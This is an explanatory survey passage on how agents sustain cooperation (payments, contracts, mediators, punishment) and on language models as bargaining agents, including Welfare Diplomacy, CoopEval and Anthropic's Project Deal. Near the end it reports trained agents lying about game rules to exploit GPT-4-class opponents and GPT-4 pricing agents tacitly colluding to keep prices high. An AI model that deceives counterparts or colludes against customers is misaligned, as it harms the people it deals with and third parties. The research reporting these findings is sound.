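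### Paying partners to cooperate

If agents can transfer rewards, one can reward the other for cooperating. Suppose agent 1 transfers 1.2 points to agent 2 whenever agent 2 cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agent 2 then gains 0.2 by cooperating, and agent 1 gains 0.8, because agent 2's cooperation is worth 2 points to it. Even if agent 1 keeps defecting, the payoffs are (−1.2, −1.8), which is better for both agents than mutual defection.

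In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Jiachen Yang and colleagues trained agents to find such payments themselves. Each agent has a second network that decides how much to reward the others for their actions. Training adjusts this network by calculating how a payment would change the recipient's next learning step, and how that change would affect the payer's own reward. The calculation resembles LOLA's, but the agent influences its partner through payments as well as its own behaviour. Yang and colleagues reported that their agents outperformed both independent learners and opponent-shaping agents, often by dividing the work almost optimally.

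The agents still have to settle on a price. When agent 1 defects, any payment between 1 and 2 points makes both agents better off, but agent 1 prefers a payment close to 1 and agent 2 prefers one close to 2.

### Contracts and mediators

A voluntary payment leaves the payer free to stop. A formal contract commits the agents in advance to transfers that depend on what they do. For example, two agents could agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator 1.5 points. The Prisoner's Dilemma then becomes:

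| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Each agent now gains half a point by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any transfer above one point makes cooperation the better choice. The agents need no memory or patience, and the contract works even if they play only once, whereas the 2020 scheme relies on future punishment. But the contract needs an enforcer that can see the relevant actions and move rewards between the agents.

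Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied such contracts for reinforcement learners in 2022. They proved that if the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every equilibrium without empty threats maximises their total reward.

How the agents share that total can depend on who proposes the contract. Suppose agent 1 may propose one contract, which agent 2 can only accept or reject. Agent 1 could require agent 2 to transfer 0.9 points to it each round. Cooperation would then give payoffs of (−0.1, −1.9), and agent 2 would still do better by signing than by getting −2 from mutual defection. Agent 1 would therefore receive almost the entire gain from cooperation.

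A mediator that can choose moves for agents who delegate to it achieves a similar result without transfers. If both agents delegate, the mediator cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that agent. If agent 1 delegates, agent 2 gets −1 by delegating too and at most −2 by playing for itself. Delegating is also safe for agent 1, since the mediator will defect for it if agent 2 does not delegate.

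Dmitry Ivanov and colleagues (2023) trained mediators of this kind alongside the agents. The mediator maximises social welfare, subject to constraints that give the agents an incentive to use it. The designer therefore still has to choose a welfare function, but only for the mediator.

### Agents that learn to punish

In Clifton's scheme, the principals give each agent a punishment policy. In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) studied whether agents would learn on their own to punish. Five deep Q-learning agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. After each round, they could punish their partner (direct punishment), an agent from another pair (third-party punishment), or either, depending on the experiment. In some experiments they also chose partners based on public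 reputations, which improved when an agent cooperated or punished a defector and worsened when it defected or punished a cooperator.

Each time an agent punished another, it lost 10 points and the target lost 3, but the environment gave the punisher a bonus if the target had defected. With a bonus of 7 points, the punisher still lost a net 3 points for punishing a defector. The agents did not learn to punish, and none of the populations converged to cooperation, even when agents could earn a good reputation by punishing and could choose their partners. With a bonus of 12 points, the punisher gained a net 2 points for punishing a defector, and every population learned to cooperate.

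Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two led to the most cooperation in the shortest time. But the combination had the lowest total reward, because agents kept punishing cooperators and had twice as many opportunities to do so. Direct punishment with partner selection produced the highest total reward. Agents in this setting often punished cooperators at first, but from about episode 140 they learned that punishing was rewarded only when the target was a defector, and cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. As defectors became rare, punishing brought less reward, which left a few agents free to defect.

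The bonus makes these results hard to apply to two principals. An agent would get 12 points for punishing its partner only if the principals set up such a reward, and they would then have to agree on what counts as defection. In the simulation, the environment decides this. In the 2023 preprint of the study, Dasgupta and Musolesi list this as a limitation, along with the assumption that reputations are complete and accurate, and suggest that more realistic agents would develop their own norms.

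Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, reject the assumption that punishing pays as unrealistic. In their method, the punisher always bears a cost, and a fixed rule decides when it punishes. The method has two parts:

1. A network learns which of the partner's actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. It assigns a probability to each action, and an action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. The higher the probability, the larger the fine.
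2. The agent keeps track of how often its partner defects. If defections do not become less frequent over successive periods, the agent punishes less often, so as not to waste points on a partner that will not change.

In the Coin Game, Tang and colleagues set the maximum fine at 1.1 points, and an agent that imposes the full fine also loses 1.1 points. Stealing a coin earns 1 point, so a full fine makes it unprofitable. They also tested the method in three larger games. In a snowdrift game, four agents all gain when one of them gives up some reward to clear snow. In a stag hunt, four agents can catch more by hunting together. In a foraging game, some of the 12 agents have an incentive to eat berries whose loss harms the rest. The table shows the agents' combined rewards, excluding fines and what punishers lose by imposing them.

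| | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| **Untrained defection network** | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| **Punishment never reduced** | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

In all four games, the full method did better than the alternatives, including a version of LOLA that could also punish. Nearly all of its success comes from recognising defection. Reducing futile punishment makes no difference when every agent uses the method, because they all soon stop defecting.

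It does matter against a partner that always defects. The agent saves points by gradually punishing less, so a stubborn defector eventually goes almost unpunished. A principal that knows this rule therefore has a reason to deploy a stubborn defector. Clifton's punishment policies avoid this weakness because they are meant to make deviation unprofitable even for a partner that never changes.

Tang and colleagues prove that, if the fine is above 0.1, their agents converge to cooperation in a game where five players can each contribute to a common pool. They assume that everyone punishes defectors. They do not show that a self-interested principal would choose to deploy a punisher instead of leaving the burden of punishment to the others.

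Defining defection as whatever harms oneself also causes problems when there is more than one way to cooperate. If agent 1 plays B in Bach or Stravinsky and agent 2 plays S, each deprives the other of all its reward. Each would learn to treat the other's choice as defection and fine the other for it.

### Who chooses the outcome

The alternatives differ from the 2020 scheme in what the principals must agree on, what someone must observe, and what makes defection unattractive.

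| Approach | Agreed beforehand | Observed during play | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2020 scheme** | Welfare function, often a disagreement point | Enough of the partner's behaviour or its effects to detect deviations | A punishment policy |
| **Opponent shaping** | Nothing | From one's own payoffs and both agents' actions (DUOS) to the partner's parameters and learning rule (LOLA) | The partner learns that defecting lowers its reward |
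| **Incentive payments** | A way to transfer reward | The partner's actions and how it learns | Loss of the payment |
| **Contracts** | The contract and its enforcer | The actions named in the contract | An automatic transfer |
| **Mediators** | The mediator and its objective | Who has delegated | The mediator defects for the other agent |
| **Learned punishment** | A way to impose fines, sometimes a definition of defection | The other agents' actions | Fines |

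Opponent shaping requires the least from the principals, which is an advantage if they are rivals who will not reveal their rewards. But when there are several ways to cooperate, the agents still have to settle on one, and a supporter of explicit agreement can object that these methods leave that choice to training. In LOLA, the choice can depend on the starting parameters and step sizes. As a result, opponent-shaping agents from different training runs often failed to coordinate in Stastny and colleagues' experiments on Bach or Stravinsky.

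Training can also introduce a welfare function that nobody negotiated. When two copies of DUOS play each other during training, Lee and colleagues credit both with the average of their values. This average is half of V1 + V2, so in these games the rule learns from the utilitarian welfare function. That is a natural choice for the tournament's symmetric games. In an asymmetric game it would favour one side, as the utilitarian solution does in Bach or Stravinsky, and a principal that deployed the trained rule might never know about this bias.

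Principals who can write contracts can combine the two approaches by using a bargaining solution to select the contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with transfers and a disagreement point of (−2, −2), the Nash solution gives each agent −1. It would therefore rule out the 0.9-point fee that an agent could demand if only that agent could propose contracts.

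## Language models as the bargaining agents, 2023 to 2026

Most of the agents described so far could only choose moves in a game, so their principals had to settle everything else in advance. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text and then to follow instructions, can settle some of this itself. It can propose a division, argue that the division is fair, and warn its partner what will happen if the partner breaks the deal. Its principal can also state goals in ordinary words instead of writing a reward function.

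Sending a message doesn't directly reduce an agent's reward, so an agent can lie about its rewards or announce a threat that it won't carry out. Every bargaining solution also needs the numbers V1 and V2, which goals stated in words don't supply, so researchers usually have the models play for points or money. Self-play is less artificial than it was for small networks, because two principals may well deploy copies of the same commercial model.

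### Welfare Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers exchange private messages, move military units and compete for territories called supply centres. The first to hold 18 centres wins, so all seven can't cooperate indefinitely. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, a project that Clifton co-supervised, changed three rules:

1. Each winter, a country earns welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its military units.
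2. The game ends after a fixed number of years.
3. Each player tries to maximise its own points, and nobody wins outright.

A country with five centres and five units earns no points that year, while one with five centres and one unit earns four. All seven countries do better if they disarm together, but a disarmed country is easy to invade.

Mukobi and colleagues proved that peace can be an equilibrium in a simplified version of Welfare Diplomacy with at least six countries. Each country starts with one unit and one centre, and takes a neighbouring neutral centre on the first turn. In a chosen year, all the countries disband their units. If one country deviates, the others seize its centres so that it can't gain.

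The earlier the countries disband their armies, the more points they all earn, but the more they depend on the threat of retaliation. If they wait until the final winter, nobody has time to exploit the disarmament. If they disband earlier, a deviator can rebuild its army and take undefended centres, and the others have to coordinate a response. When exactly two years remain after disarmament, a deviator has time to profit but the others don't have time to retaliate, so the equilibrium fails.

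The game also contains bargaining problems. If two countries border the same neutral centre, there are two peaceful equilibria, and a different country takes the centre in each. The product of everyone's points is the same in both, so the Nash formula can't be used to choose between them.

Mukobi and colleagues scored the models by the seventh root of Nash welfare, which is the product of all seven countries' gains over their disagreement points. They set every disagreement point to 0, which is what a country earns if it keeps a unit for every centre it holds. The models did not have to estimate this fallback or bargain over it. If six countries average 4 points a year and the seventh averages 1, the score is about 3.3, and the ordinary average is about 3.6.

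Six models took part: GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without instruction training, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. Each controlled all seven countries in five ten-year games, with three rounds of messages per turn. GPT-4 had the highest Nash welfare and Claude Instant 1.2 the lowest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than a policy that moved at random, but many of the other models did not.

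The peace was easy to exploit. An exploiter began by following GPT-4's policy. Once the other countries had ten or fewer units in total, or three years had passed, it switched to a network trained to win ordinary Diplomacy. When it had captured more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it returned to GPT-4's policy, disarmed and collected points. A single exploiter profited at the others' expense, but when there were two, each gained less because they had to share what they conquered.

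The models failed both to detect exploitation and to punish it. They kept disarming beside openly aggressive neighbours, did not organise a joint defence, and kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it had attacked. Each set of exploiters was tested in only one game, so the size of the gains from exploitation is uncertain. The experiment also provides little evidence about agreement on a welfare function, because the countries negotiated over moves and all seven ran on the same model.

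### Retaliation, mediators and contracts

In simpler games, some models retaliate too little and others too much. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as people typically do. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when their opponents seldom defected. GPT-4 defected permanently after its opponent defected once, even if the opponent later cooperated. This strategy, called grim trigger, did no better than constant defection in the Coin Game.

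Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of sustaining cooperation among newer models. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four social dilemmas in every combination, three times each, making more than 50,000 decisions. They were instructed to maximise their own points.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulated selection process, in which models with higher payoffs gradually made up a larger share of the population.

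| Setting | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **One-shot game** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repeated game, same partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **New partner each round, with the partner's record** | 0.32 | not measured |
| **The same, with the records of earlier partners too** | 0.23 | not measured |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The repeated games test punishment. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, which is equivalent to γ = 0.8. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, as in the earlier one, grim trigger can sustain cooperation with a γ of only ½. The models therefore had enough reason to cooperate, but they achieved only 59% of the possible gain across the four games. Selection raised this to 99%, which suggests that successful models were sustaining cooperation in their own interest. But selection also removed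 the weaker models, and a principal can't choose which model its counterpart deploys.

Mediators and contracts test whether the models can agree. Each model proposed rules for a mediator or a contract specifying payments. All the players then voted for every proposal they would accept, and the one with the most approvals took effect, with ties broken at random. Contracts produced the most cooperation but divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning earned an average of 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56, with a wide margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

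Models can vote for a contract without agreeing on a welfare function. In all four games, full cooperation gives the players equal payoffs, so they have an obvious target. The models also almost never cited inequality aversion as a reason for their decisions. Neither Tewolde and colleagues nor Mukobi and colleagues had models first agree on a welfare function and then detect and punish departures from it.

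### Training by reinforcement learning

The models in those experiments had no special training for the games. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports that when two models each learned from their own rewards in three social dilemmas, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy, even where they had started out fairly cooperative.

Trust-and-Split is the most revealing of the three games. In each of several rounds, two players divide ten coins, each worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine who values the coins more, so neither player knows this at first. Each sends one message and then states how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests.

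When two greedy players both ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other. Over many rounds, each averages 27.5 points per round. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, that player gets 100 points and the other gets 0, so each averages 50.

The table compares Qwen models with seven billion parameters, trained in three ways. The first group learned from their own rewards, the second from the sum of both agents' rewards, and the third by Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method that rewards reciprocity. Each figure is the row agent's average points per round over eight training runs.

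| | Against own-reward agent | Against summed-reward agent | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own reward** | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| **Summed reward** | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

The summed-reward agents cooperate but do not punish, and selfish agents exploit them badly. If one principal deploys Advantage Alignment, the other does best by deploying it too, earning 41.6 compared with 37.1 or 30.0 for the other two options. If one principal deploys a selfish agent, the other also does best with a selfish agent. Mutual cooperation and mutual greed are therefore both learning equilibria among these three options, although the averages supporting the first are noisy. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greed.

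A stronger test is to train a new agent specifically to exploit a fixed one. Against the Advantage Alignment agents, the new agents learned to cooperate. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model used with little reasoning, they learned to take most of the coins. Language made this easier because one of their methods was to misstate the rules. An agent holding scissors would claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this even though it could have checked the claim against the rules.

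These experiments test detection and punishment under favourable conditions. Both hands and both requests become public after every round, so an agent can easily tell whether its partner lied or took too much. Companies, by contrast, seldom learn afterwards what a deal was worth to the other side. In the table, each Advantage Alignment agent also played against a copy from its own training run (self-play). The method did not transfer directly to another model, Olmo 3 7B, where all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

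The training doesn't test whether the players can agree on a welfare function, because each is equally likely to be the one who values the coins more, so using the sum of rewards also treats them equally over time.

Shaping can also benefit only one side. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, one copy of Gemma 2 2B learned to influence another that was learning independently. The table gives average rewards per round across 100 test games for each pair. The shaped pairs came from five training runs, and the ordinary pairs from five or ten.

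| Game | Two independent learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Stag Hunt, the shaper led both players to the better equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it pushed its partner's payoff well below the 1 point that the partner could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Principals who trained two independent learners to find the disagreement point would estimate it at (1, 1), but a principal that deployed such a learner against a shaper could earn much less.

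The outcome also depended on the shaper's own goal. Both players cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the shaper received a bonus for mutual cooperation. When it instead received the sum of both payoffs, the shaper cooperates and its partner defects in the game's equilibrium. The shaper cooperates even with a defector because doing so adds more to its partner's payoff than it subtracts from the shaper's. One principal therefore can't safely adopt the utilitarian welfare function unilaterally without some form of punishment.

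### How models divide a surplus

Many bargaining experiments concern a single price. Suppose a seller will accept at least $500 for a car and a buyer will pay at most $900. The surplus is $400, and neither gains anything if they don't agree. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of honesty between language models that bargain, uses the Nash solution as its benchmark. In this example, that is the midpoint, $700.

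In this kind of game, the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions also give the midpoint, while all prices from $500 to $900 are equally good under the utilitarian solution. The experiments can therefore show whether models split a surplus equally, but not which of the solutions that give the midpoint they would favour.

Language models often don't split the gains from bargaining equally. According to *Who Should Know What?* (2026), giving both sides full information can lead to more deals but a less even split of the gains. When there was little time to bargain, full information also increased the share of whichever side moved first. The effects of disclosure varied between models. A simulator that gives both sides the same facts, as in Clifton's scheme, might therefore help them reach a deal without making it fair.

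Training can also aim at an unequal division. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measures each side's share of the surplus and treats a larger share as a sign of a more effective agent. At a price of $800 in the example, the seller gets 75% of the surplus and would count as the better bargainer, but principals who had agreed on the Nash solution would see that price as a departure from it.

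In practice, the disagreement point is more complicated than a payoff of zero. The benchmark *PieArena* (2026) includes outside options, and allows that risk, effort or reputation may lead a party to reject a deal exactly as good as its outside option. An agreement that leaves one side barely better off than its outside option may therefore fail even if both sides calculate correctly.

An agent's bargaining style may also affect how value is divided. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyses a negotiation competition between agents following instructions written by their designers. Warmth was crucial to success, but instructions that emphasised dominance helped agents claim more of the value in the deals they made. A principal that wants a larger share may therefore have reason to deploy a tougher agent, much as principals in the earlier game of Chicken had reason to make theirs inflexible.

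### Agents that trade for real people

In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude models buy and sell belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees. In the run whose trades were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

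Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12.

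The participants did not notice, rating deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. If principals had agreed on a bargaining solution beforehand, they could at least have compared each price with it. Without such a standard, a person may not realise that a stronger agent is taking most of the gain.

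Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect after Anthropic controlled for the higher prices those sellers had asked for. This contrasts with the competition's finding about dominance, but the participants were colleagues trading cheap goods in a market that was not especially competitive.

The trial tested negotiation for real principals, but not a shared welfare function or the detection and punishment of deviations. The 2020 scheme also assumes that an agent's rewards reflect what its principal wants, and a short conversation may not be enough to establish that. The trial's interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

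### Collusion against third parties

An agreement between two agents can harm people outside it. For example, two sellers face a social dilemma if each gains by undercutting the other but both earn more when prices are high. Their cooperation hurts their customers, and agents that can detect and punish deviations could keep prices high.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested for collusion between language models in a simulated market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. With their demand formula, the competitive price is about 1.47, and each firm earns about 22.3 per period. If both charge about 1.92, as a monopolist owning both firms would, each earns about 33.7, but total sales fall from about 94 units to 73.

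If both firms are charging the monopoly price, one could earn about 41.2 for one period by cutting its price to about 1.66. It would gain 7.4 once, then lose 11.4 in every later period if its rival responded by pricing competitively from then on. This threat deters undercutting when γ is at least about 0.39, so even fairly impatient firms could sustain the monopoly price.

Fish and colleagues gave each firm a pricing agent based on GPT-4. The agents saw previous prices and their own sales and profits, but could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation. The agents played 21 runs of 300 periods under each of two sets of instructions. Both sets led to prices and profits above the competitive level. Total profits were close to the monopoly maximum under the set that repeated the instruction to focus on long-run profit. The other set, which included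 a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales, led to lower prices than the first.

The agents' behaviour looked like mild punishment. When one firm lowered its price, the other tended to respond with lower prices for several periods, and the effect gradually faded. Price data alone can't show how an agent would have responded to a larger cut, so Fish and colleagues also examined the plans the agents wrote for themselves. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

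The researchers tested whether such plans affected prices by restarting the simulations at early periods and replacing the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This is evidence that fear of retaliation helped keep prices up, but such sentences were rare in the original plans, which suggests that this fear was not the only cause.

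The main result also held with GPT-5.2, with random noise in the market, and when the two firms used different pricing agents. Fish and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learning agents also sustained high prices with similar punishments. Unlike language models, those agents needed long training. They were also easy for competitors to exploit, and both problems had made some economists doubt that firms would use them.

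These agents detected and punished price cuts, as in the 2020 scheme, but they never agreed on a welfare function. An explicit agreement would not protect customers unless the welfare function counted their losses, and two sellers have little reason to count those losses. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to make AI systems better at cooperating without also making them better at colluding against the people who oversee them. They prefer tests in which success requires all the players to cooperate, but this leaves out the customers in a pricing game, who are not players.

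Neither set of instructions called for collusion, but small, seemingly harmless changes in wording moved profits closer to the monopoly level. Regulators therefore can't solve the problem just by banning instructions to collude.
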